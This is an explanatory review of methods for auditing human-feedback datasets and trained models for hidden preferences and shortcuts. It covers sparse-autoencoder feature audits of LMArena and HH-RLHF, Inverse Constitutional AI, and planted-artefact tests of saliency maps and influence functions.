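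An SAE may need tens of thousands of features to describe a model's internal activations, but far fewer to describe how two answers to the same prompt differ. When Movva and colleagues used 128 features instead of 32, more were redundant and predictions of the raters' choices didn't improve.

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices. They reveal what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the differences between responses on which raters could express a view. The third step reveals *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict what raters chose. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, the choices can't show whether people prefer secular values to traditional ones. An auditor who looked only at expressed preferences might wrongly conclude that the raters didn't care.

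A developer can check how the responses in a dataset differ before paying anyone to rate them. In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to start conversations about values. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and they differ mostly in style and in whether the model engages with the question. The responses in Community Alignment came from a single model that was asked for four responses reflecting diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice.

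The features explain some datasets much better than others. Predictions based on the features had an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, the features did almost as well as the reward model (0.700 against 0.716). On HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, they did much worse (0.587 against 0.789). Most of that gap arises before the SAE is applied, because predictions from the embeddings reached only 0.647. A list of popular and unpopular features therefore leaves out most of what makes the choices in HH-RLHF predictable.

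Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The audit therefore can't reveal whether raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

Some independent evidence suggests that the features reflect people's reasons. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

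Preferences often differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to win on LMArena and Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, so developers who mix these datasets may train a model on contradictory signals. Raters within one dataset also disagree. Community Alignment's raters preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Refusals and sustainability

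The strongest preference in LMArena is against refusing a request, which lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points when length is held constant. The paper's text describes this figure as the difference in win rate between a response that refuses and one whose opponent refuses, which would mean a refusal wins about 34.5% of otherwise even comparisons. The paper's formula instead seems to measure the drop from an even chance, which would mean a refusal wins only 19%.

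Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. The raters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

To test whether this pattern affects a trained model, the researchers swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and then trained a reward model. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, this model scored 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels. Scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

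The original reward model's 8.9% is far below chance, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The experiment changed only the labels, which makes it much stronger evidence that this pattern in the data affects models than the 31-point penalty is. However, the relabelled model was still wrong more than half the time, and the experiment didn't test a chatbot trained with that model.

The original labels correctly recorded what LMArena's visitors chose, so swapping them reflects a judgement that a chatbot shouldn't learn from those choices. The same judgement affects how existing chatbots compare, because LMArena ranks them by visitors' choices. After the researchers relabelled the 1,000 pairs, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

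In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Someone who wants ideas for a holiday, for instance, may be annoyed by advice about eco-friendly hotels. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

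The raters' attitudes may still matter. The size of the penalty varied significantly with their politics and country, and irrelevance alone doesn't obviously explain that variation. The regression can't separate the effect of attitudes from that of irrelevance because its only variables are the feature, the length and the choice.

Movva and colleagues raise the risk that a reward model might learn the penalty as a shortcut and mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who asked about it. Finding out whether a particular reward model does this requires an explanation of that model. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, describes a trained reward model by how its preferences change when the responses change. It identified preferences for friendly, validating language and for step-by-step explanations.

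Attributions for single words are less helpful here. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) applied SHAP to a reward model's scores for two replies to someone who drank heavily. The word "alcohol" received an attribution of 0.72 in the reply raters chose and 0.14 in the one they rejected. These attributions reflect how the model treated the word in each context, and don't show whether raters generally like or dislike replies that mention alcohol.

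### When a language model does the rating

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because human ratings are expensive. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same SAE method to choices that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made on 27,734 pairs of responses. Claude and GPT-5.1 were about six percentage points less favourable than people to responses that fulfilled harmful requests. All three models preferred concrete, measurable advice to advice that embraced uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter.

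The SAE's features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. A neural network trained to predict the choices from the embeddings reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 features extracted from it had reliable descriptions, compared with 18 for the SAE. The embeddings therefore contain much of what determines the judges' choices that the SAE's readable features don't capture.

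One of the paper's comparisons needs checking. On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1's choices matched the human ones only about 30% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The model and Reddit's users may have opposite preferences, but swapped labels would produce the same figure. The same doubt applies to the finding that GPT-5.1 tends to reject legal advice that points to outside resources, while Reddit's users favor it.

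### Labelling texts with a reader model

The methods above need pairs of responses and a record of which one won, and most training text has neither. As the first section described, Jiang and colleagues pass texts through a fixed reader model and use an SAE's features as labels. Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire had trained the SAE, which has 65,536 features, on a large collection of chatbot conversations. For each document, the method records each feature's highest activation on any word or part of a word, then treats the feature as present or absent.

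One use of these labels is to look for features that appear together unexpectedly. The measure is *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). If P(i) is the share of documents with feature i and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j, then

NPMI = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

A score of 0 means that the two features occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that neither occurs without the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and all 10 contain emojis. If no other text contains emojis, the score is log(100) / log(100) = 1, even though the pattern covers only 1% of the texts. If 90 other texts also contain emojis, the score falls to log(10) / log(100) = 0.5.

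Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the method keeps only pairs of features whose descriptions have different meanings.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with emojis or baseball rules with slang, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered these combinations. A language model that read the same texts and listed unexpected correlations found the added combinations only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

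They then searched 5,000 online comments from CivilComments, a dataset often used to train filters for abusive language. Features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion, and a language model that checked the comments mostly confirmed this. A filter trained on such data might learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. One could check a particular filter by changing only the religion in a harmless comment and seeing whether the filter's output changes.

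The method produces many leads for a person to sort through. The roughly 61,500 features with descriptions form about 1.9 billion pairs. Some correlations reflect only where the text came from. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, questions and answers were correlated with software because much of the text came from StackExchange, a group of websites where programmers help each other.

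### An odd phrase in Tulu-3

Jiang and colleagues examined a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses from the public training data of Tulu-3, a language model. They found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the response. When they read the examples, they found that many answers to mathematics questions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison had missed this pattern.

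The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. It is unclear whether Tulu-3's developers meant their own model to learn the phrase.

The researchers listed five features of the prompts that might trigger the phrase, including several parts and a character. These features occurred together in the training data, so they could not tell by counting which ones the model would respond to. They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts that varied the features separately. The model produced the phrase in response to problems with several parts and a character, including some coding problems. It produced the phrase less often in response to coding questions with one part and no character.

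This is good evidence that the pattern in the data affected the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different later training, never used the phrase. A stricter test would retrain Tulu-3 on data without the phrase, but such a specific phrase is unlikely to have another source. The data audit correctly predicted that the model would use the phrase, but the researchers had to test the model to learn that it also did so outside mathematics. An auditor who checked the model's outputs only on mathematics prompts would have missed the coding cases.

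### Asking a language model for the reasons

Language models can also propose explanations directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse an existing training method in which a language model rates responses according to a written list of principles, known as a constitution. They start with the ratings and look for the principles:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
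2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to the data, marking which response it favours or that it isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest.

Among potentially biased principles, a preference for numbered lists matched 62% to 73% of the relevant choices in three datasets. A preference for neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but 41% in LMArena, which is consistent with Movva and colleagues' finding that the datasets conflict.

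The extracted principles are useful because a person can edit them and a model can apply them to new data. Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices in a dataset, so that the rejected responses counted as preferred, and extracted principles from 65 pairs. These principles raised GPT-4o's agreement with new reversed choices from 27% to 66%. On the original choices, however, GPT-4o did about as well without any principles. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the principles explain the data, because it can come from preferences the model already has.

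Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from each method on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 SAE features significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses prompting. The prompting method missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers and Community Alignment's penalty for sustainability, and it tended to give general principles such as answering the question directly. But when a single regression included both sets of features, 21 of the prompting method's features still added information. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight of its features did so, compared with only four from the SAE. An auditor would therefore learn more from using both methods than from using either alone.

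*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) relies even more on the language model's general knowledge. The model gives reasons for choosing each of two options without being told which one a person chose, then condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as how private an action is. This helps to exclude differences that nobody would care about. When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume that class sizes mattered and alphabetical order didn't, but a statistical model may not distinguish the two explanations.

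The dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only about 6% for chatbot responses. People may ignore most of the variation, so low coverage isn't necessarily a failure, but it is more of a problem for finding faults in training data. No sensible person would give "I hope it is correct" as a reason for preferring an answer, so a method that starts from sensible reasons would probably miss it.

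### Can SAEs be trusted with this job?

SAEs have done badly in several other tests. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using an SAE's features did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. In another study, with 500 concepts, simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting a concept in a text. Prompting and further training also beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, a research team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority.

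Peng and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *What's In My Human Feedback?*, argue that these results concern concepts the researcher already knows. An SAE only approximates a model's activations, so its features contain less information than the activations and are a poor starting point for detecting a known concept. But a researcher has to think of a concept, such as sustainability, before training a classifier for it. An SAE provides a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick out those that predict the raters' choices.

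They add that a researcher can check a discovery without the SAE. If a feature suggests that raters penalise sustainability, people or a language model can mark which responses mention it and repeat the calculation. An unreliable feature then wastes some time but needn't lead to a false conclusion. This is a strong argument about false alarms, but it doesn't help with concepts the SAE missed, because nobody knows to check them.

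Some researchers nevertheless use SAEs to control models. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features linked to formatting to make reward models less biased towards particular formats. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains an SAE-like network to separate attributes such as length and sycophancy, but adds labelled supervision because sparsity alone doesn't determine which feature represents which attribute. This need for labels fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw, though they accept that better methods may make SAEs useful for known concepts too.

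Misses can result from *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. For example, a feature for racial slurs might activate on slurs while the general feature for offensive language does not, so a count based on the general feature would be too low. An SAE can also split one concept into several features, each too weakly linked to the raters' choices to stand out. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that absorption affects their method and that the SAE's training data limit what it can find. About 4,000 features in their SAE had no description, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful features, which an auditor searching for toxic text might need.

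Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how many concepts SAEs miss. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. Yet three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

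Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real language model while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be described and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts. Readable features therefore aren't good evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. The result doesn't mean that SAE features are meaningless, because the other parts still learned from the data.

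An audit of data needs features that pick out texts with something in common, and descriptions that fit those texts. The features don't have to match the concepts a model uses. Movva and colleagues compared an SAE with simpler ways to find such features. On average, 19.6 of the SAE's 32 features had reliable descriptions, compared with 4.9 for principal components, a standard way to summarise the main variation in data. The 32 embedding numbers that varied the most, with no further processing, averaged 12.7. The SAE clearly helps, but the unprocessed numbers gave almost two-thirds as many reliable descriptions, and a partly random SAE would be a stronger baseline. Two SAEs trained from different random starting points found similar features in HH-RLHF, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on chance.

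The bias towards common features affects the two kinds of audit differently. Jiang and colleagues could find a combination in 1% of their texts because the reader's SAE had learned from a much larger collection, where neither foreign languages nor emojis are rare, and only the combination was unusual. Movva and colleagues train a new SAE with 32 features on each dataset, so a difference that occurs in very few pairs is unlikely to get its own feature. The examples they highlight occur in 4% to 45% of pairs. A rare but dangerous pattern could therefore go unnoticed. Training data could also go unnoticed if its effect on a model can't be inferred from its content.

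## Controlled tests of whether explanations expose a model's reliance on bias

Unlike audits of a dataset, explanations of a trained model should be able to show whether it relies on a shortcut. Checking whether they do is hard because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model relies on. Researchers therefore plant an artefact in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and test whether an explanation would reveal this reliance to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

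The last condition matters because someone who already suspects a shortcut, such as the ruler, can test for it directly. Explanations would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects.

### Planting a hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) established the design for these tests in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to judge a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added one of three artefacts (a hospital's text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

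To confirm that a model relied on an artefact, they took images that the model assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many switched to the planted class. If 180 of 200 images switch, the *spurious score* is 0.9. They called a model biased if it scored above 0.85, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

They then tested three families of explanation method:

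- **Feature attribution.** They used plain gradients, which produce the saliency maps described in the first section, and three variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.
- **Concept activation.** TCAV uses concept activation vectors to measure how sensitive the output is to a chosen concept.
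- **Training-data attribution.** Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's error on a test image.

For feature attribution, they compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

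| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Biased model against clean model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the image, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted it fairly well, but so did the clean model's to some extent, even though the tag hardly affected that model's output. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored higher on the clean model (0.76) than on the biased one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag.

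Guided Backprop highlighted the tag best in the biased model but was also the most prone to false alarms. We would expect this from a method that picks out conspicuous shapes regardless of what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that such methods are insensitive to the parameters in a network's later layers.

The comparison on untagged images represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this auditor. This fits the results for Guided Backprop, whose heatmaps for the two models were very similar. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their heatmaps differed. But two clean models would probably also produce somewhat different heatmaps, so these scores don't show how much of the difference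 was due to the tag.

All four attribution methods struggled with the blurred background, even when it was in the image they were explaining.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. They also tested six concepts that a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, and found no statistically significant difference between biased and clean models. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but an auditor who tested only medical concepts would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

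Influence functions worked well when the test image contained the artefact, because more of the highest-ranked training images then contained it too. But the auditor has to choose such a test image and notice what the training images have in common. A common check on these rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. This check can make a biased model look better, because a model that relies on a tag found in only one class will tend to score well.

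The paper also reports a study in which 200 people used these explanations. Participants who had not been warned about the artefact did not clearly reject the biased models with any method. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can help confirm a suspicion about a visible artefact. To do this, the auditor needs an image that contains the artefact and has to explain the model's output for the class associated with it.

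### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Replying to this work, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They built a fake method that produced heatmaps of pure noise. Its heatmaps of a biased model scored 0.965 for how well they matched the right answer, when a perfect method would score 1.

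The *Explainer Divergence Score* replaces the human reader with a classifier that sees one explanation at a time and decides whether it came from a biased or a clean model. For each artefact, 100 biased and 100 clean models were trained. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on those of the remaining 30. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 0.5.

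The idea comes from information theory. The Jensen–Shannon divergence D measures how much two distributions differ. For the explanations of biased and clean models, it is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never overlap. The best possible classifier would have an average loss of

loss = 1 − D

so its loss would reveal how much information the explanations contain about the bias. Real classifiers usually fell short of the best possible one, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

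They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients.

| Images | Artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
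| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even for heatmaps of images that had no artefact and belonged to a different class from the one where it was planted. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the bias to a person. Explanations can therefore contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it in them.

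The result doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of models with the same artefact as the test models. Anyone who can train 100 models with a planted stripe already knows about the stripe, and could add it to some images and see whether the output changes. The scores also don't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a model that relies on hospital tags.

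The classifier also doesn't identify the shortcut, since it outputs only "biased" or "clean". It may have learned to recognise some side effect of training on different images. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious correlation can change how a model processes unrelated classes.

### Why a faithful explanation can miss a bias

An explanation can be *faithful*, correctly describing what the model's output depends on, without showing a reader that the model is biased.

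The ruler model from the first section outputs 1 ("malignant") if there is a ruler and 0 if there isn't. Half of the photographs contain a ruler, so its average output is 0.5. If the model received its input as a table with a column for the ruler, SHAP would give that column a score of −0.5 for a case without a ruler, and the auditor could see that the missing ruler caused the output.

In a photograph, no pixel represents the missing ruler. A faithful heatmap might highlight the place where rulers usually lie, but the auditor would see only skin there. Delzer and Bender note that heatmaps of a biased model can look reasonable when the image lacks the artefact. An auditor might have to look at many heatmaps before finding one that reveals the shortcut.

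Heatmaps also don't show which property of the highlighted area a model relies on. If a model relies on background blur, a heatmap may correctly highlight the background, but the auditor may think the model recognises grass. If a model relies on the colour cast of a particular camera, the heatmap may highlight the lesion, which is where a dermatologist would look.

### Finding the artefact in the training images

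If the artefact is missing from the test image, an auditor can look for it in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines training-data attribution with a heatmap to show which part of which training image affected an output.

They first calculate how the model's internal numbers would have to change to reduce its error on the test image. This is a list of numbers, g(test), and they calculate a similar list, g(train), for each training image. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

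S = cos( g(train), g(test) )

A score near 1 means that learning from the training image would also help with the test image, and a negative score means that it would increase the error on the test image. A heatmap of the training image then shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change S.

One test of the method used a model trained to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square added to the corner of the training images of sheep. The model learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, a standard heatmap method called Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the new method's heatmap highlighted the square.

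When Bacha and George added the square to a larger share of the training images, the model relied on it more and the heatmaps gave it more importance. The heatmaps would probably not have changed this way if the method highlighted the square only because it was conspicuous, as Guided Backprop seemed to do with the hospital tag.

They also tested whether the heatmaps identify the pixels that matter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept the 20% of the training image's pixels with the highest heatmap values, replaced the rest with an average value and trained the model for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. Using the heatmap to select pixels was significantly better than random selection for every share they tested from 10% to 60%.

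The sheep experiment is good evidence that a training image can reveal a shortcut that a heatmap of the test image can't. But the method requires access to the training data, and a person has to recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant. That is easy when the region is a red square that Bacha and George added themselves. If the training images of sheep had blurred backgrounds instead, the heatmaps would have the same trouble showing what the model responds to.

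### Looking for biased concepts in a model's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) need only the model and a separate set of images with correct class labels to search for shortcuts. They do not use the original training data or labels for the bias.

The main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. If a model mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the missing evidence is probably the water, since the bird is in the picture. If it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, water in the background probably caused the error.

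The method first divides the model's activations for each class into about ten concepts. For each misclassified image, it then changes the activations slightly in the direction that would correct the mistake, and records which concepts switch on or off. A concept's bias score is

score = ½ (share of missed cases where it switches on + share of false alarms where it switches off)

where each share is net of changes in the opposite direction. If correcting the mistakes switches the water concept on in 80% of missed waterbirds and off in 60% of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, its score is 0.7. The argument assumes that evidence of the bird itself is rarely what is missing. That is less safe when a bird is small or partly hidden, because the correction might then switch on a legitimate concept such as the shape of the beak.

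On Waterbirds, concepts with a score above 0.55 mostly represented backgrounds. When Vitry and colleagues removed these concepts from the model's activations, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it slightly, to 43.7%. The model therefore relied on the high-scoring concepts and didn't only encode them.

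Another test used a model that identifies blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave an average of 45.4%, but the results varied so much between runs that this comparison is less convincing than the one for Waterbirds.

The flagged concepts had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. At least one seems to have represented the shape and length of hair, judging by the image patches that activated it most. Vitry and colleagues think that such concepts carry partial information about gender. An auditor might easily see nothing wrong with a model that relied on a "hair" concept to detect blond hair.

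The method can also raise false alarms. The threshold for flagging a concept is 0.55, but in models trained on coloured digits with no bias, the scores were only shown to stay at or below 0.7. Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold using datasets whose biases they already knew. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, and a model may make few on images that contain the same spurious correlation as its training data.

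### Flagging unfair predictions about hate speech

In text, it is easier to change an attribute while leaving the rest of the input alone. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used this to study models that classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They didn't plant an artefact. Instead, they measured how unfairly a model treated each comment by replacing words for one group with words for another:

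unfairness = | P(original comment) − average P(comment about each other group) |

P is the probability of the class the model chose for the original comment. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic. If the probability is 60% when the comment is about Christians and 50% when it is about Jews, the average of those two is 55% and the unfairness is 25 percentage points.

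Wang and colleagues then measured how important the identity words were, using 16 variants of feature attribution, and correlated this importance with the unfairness. Two types of method generally did well across models and kinds of bias. *Occlusion*, which removes a word and measures how much the output changes, did best on BERT, a small language model trained for this task. On Qwen3-4B, a chatbot model prompted to classify the comments, the best methods were gradient-based ones that measured the size of a word's effect and ignored its direction. Variants that averaged positive and negative values did much worse, probably because they depend on the direction being correct.

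Faithfulness did not explain which methods were good at flagging unfair predictions. One possible reason is that faithfulness and unfairness involve different comparisons. Suppose removing the word "Muslim" from a comment lowers the predicted probability of toxicity by 30 percentage points, but replacing it with "Christian" or "Jewish" changes nothing. A faithful attribution gives "Muslim" a high score because the word affects the output, yet by the replacement test the model treats the three groups equally. Faithfulness also depends on every word in the comment, so a method could be accurate for most words but wrong about the identity word.

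These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than finding an unknown bias because the researchers supplied the list of identity words in advance. Occlusion, which removes a word, also closely resembles the unfairness test, which replaces the word, so some correlation between them was likely.

The explanations identified biased predictions better than language models acting as judges. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments that mentioned race and flagged the half with the highest scores from one of the gradient-based methods. The average unfairness was 5.02 among the flagged predictions and 0.09 among the rest. When they asked Qwen3-4B itself which predictions relied on bias, it flagged only 86, and these were less unfair on average than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 compared with 2.35 for the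 rest.

Explanations were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly by swapping the identity words in a separate set of comments, and the direct measurement often took less computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes its attributions, which makes them hard to compare across models.

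They also used the attributions during training, by penalising models for giving weight to identity words. This improved many of the fairness measures, usually with little loss of accuracy. Occlusion and most of the methods that ignore direction could still flag unfair predictions afterwards, but methods based on attention, the weight the model gives each word when processing the others, became much less reliable. An auditor should therefore not use an explanation as evidence of fairness if the developer trained the model to improve that same explanation. Earlier research cited in the paper shows that a developer can deliberately build a biased model whose explanations don't reveal the bias.

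### Using explanations to correct a model

Explanations can be useful even if they don't name the shortcut, as long as they help to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct biased image models, three of which use explanations:

- **CFKD** generates counterfactual images that flip the model's output, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed. If the model now outputs "smiling" because a watermark is bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and the image joins the training set.
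- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the activations that represents the artefact and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and retrains the model with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- **DFR** retrains only the model's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole model, giving more weight to the groups on which it does worst.

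A group here is a combination of class and artefact, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the versions with the strongest correlation, the artefact matched the class in 98% of images. One model scored 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation, but 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% on its worst group.

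The table shows the average accuracy across groups, in percent, for those versions and for Follicles, a medical dataset with a natural correlation.

| Task | Artefact | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
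| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colouring | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine comparisons. It failed on a second version of the cancer dataset, where the average stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR did best there, with an average of 81.8%.

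These results favour explanation-based corrections when data are scarce, but the comparison has several weaknesses. DFR normally uses images that the model hasn't seen, but here it reused training images, usually only eight per group. In most cases the model already classified all of them correctly. A model trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as CFKD's teacher, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Most validation sets contained only two images from each of the smallest groups, which made it hard to choose the best version of any corrected model.

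CFKD has an important advantage when nobody knows what the shortcut is, because the teacher has to recognise a smile but doesn't need to suspect the watermark. The other four methods need labels that show which images contain the artefact, for at least some of the data.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to obtain such labels without annotating every image. SpRAy groups similar heatmaps in the hope that each group represents a different strategy of the model. It worked almost perfectly when the artefact was background brightness. For gender, they couldn't obtain usable labels, and SpRAy often grouped the celebrities by background colour instead. In the watermark dataset, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the small groups belonged there.

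Clear heatmaps didn't always produce good groups, and some poor-looking heatmaps worked well. This is consistent with Cardozo and colleagues' finding that heatmaps contain information people can't see. Automatic clustering rarely produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew most of the groups by hand. They knew which artefact to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results.

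## Studies of whether people notice bias when shown explanations

Most of the tests in the previous section scored explanations automatically. A good score doesn't guarantee that an auditor who looks at the explanation will draw the right conclusion. To test that, researchers show people a model with a known fault and record what they conclude.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes an early and well-known experiment of this kind. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

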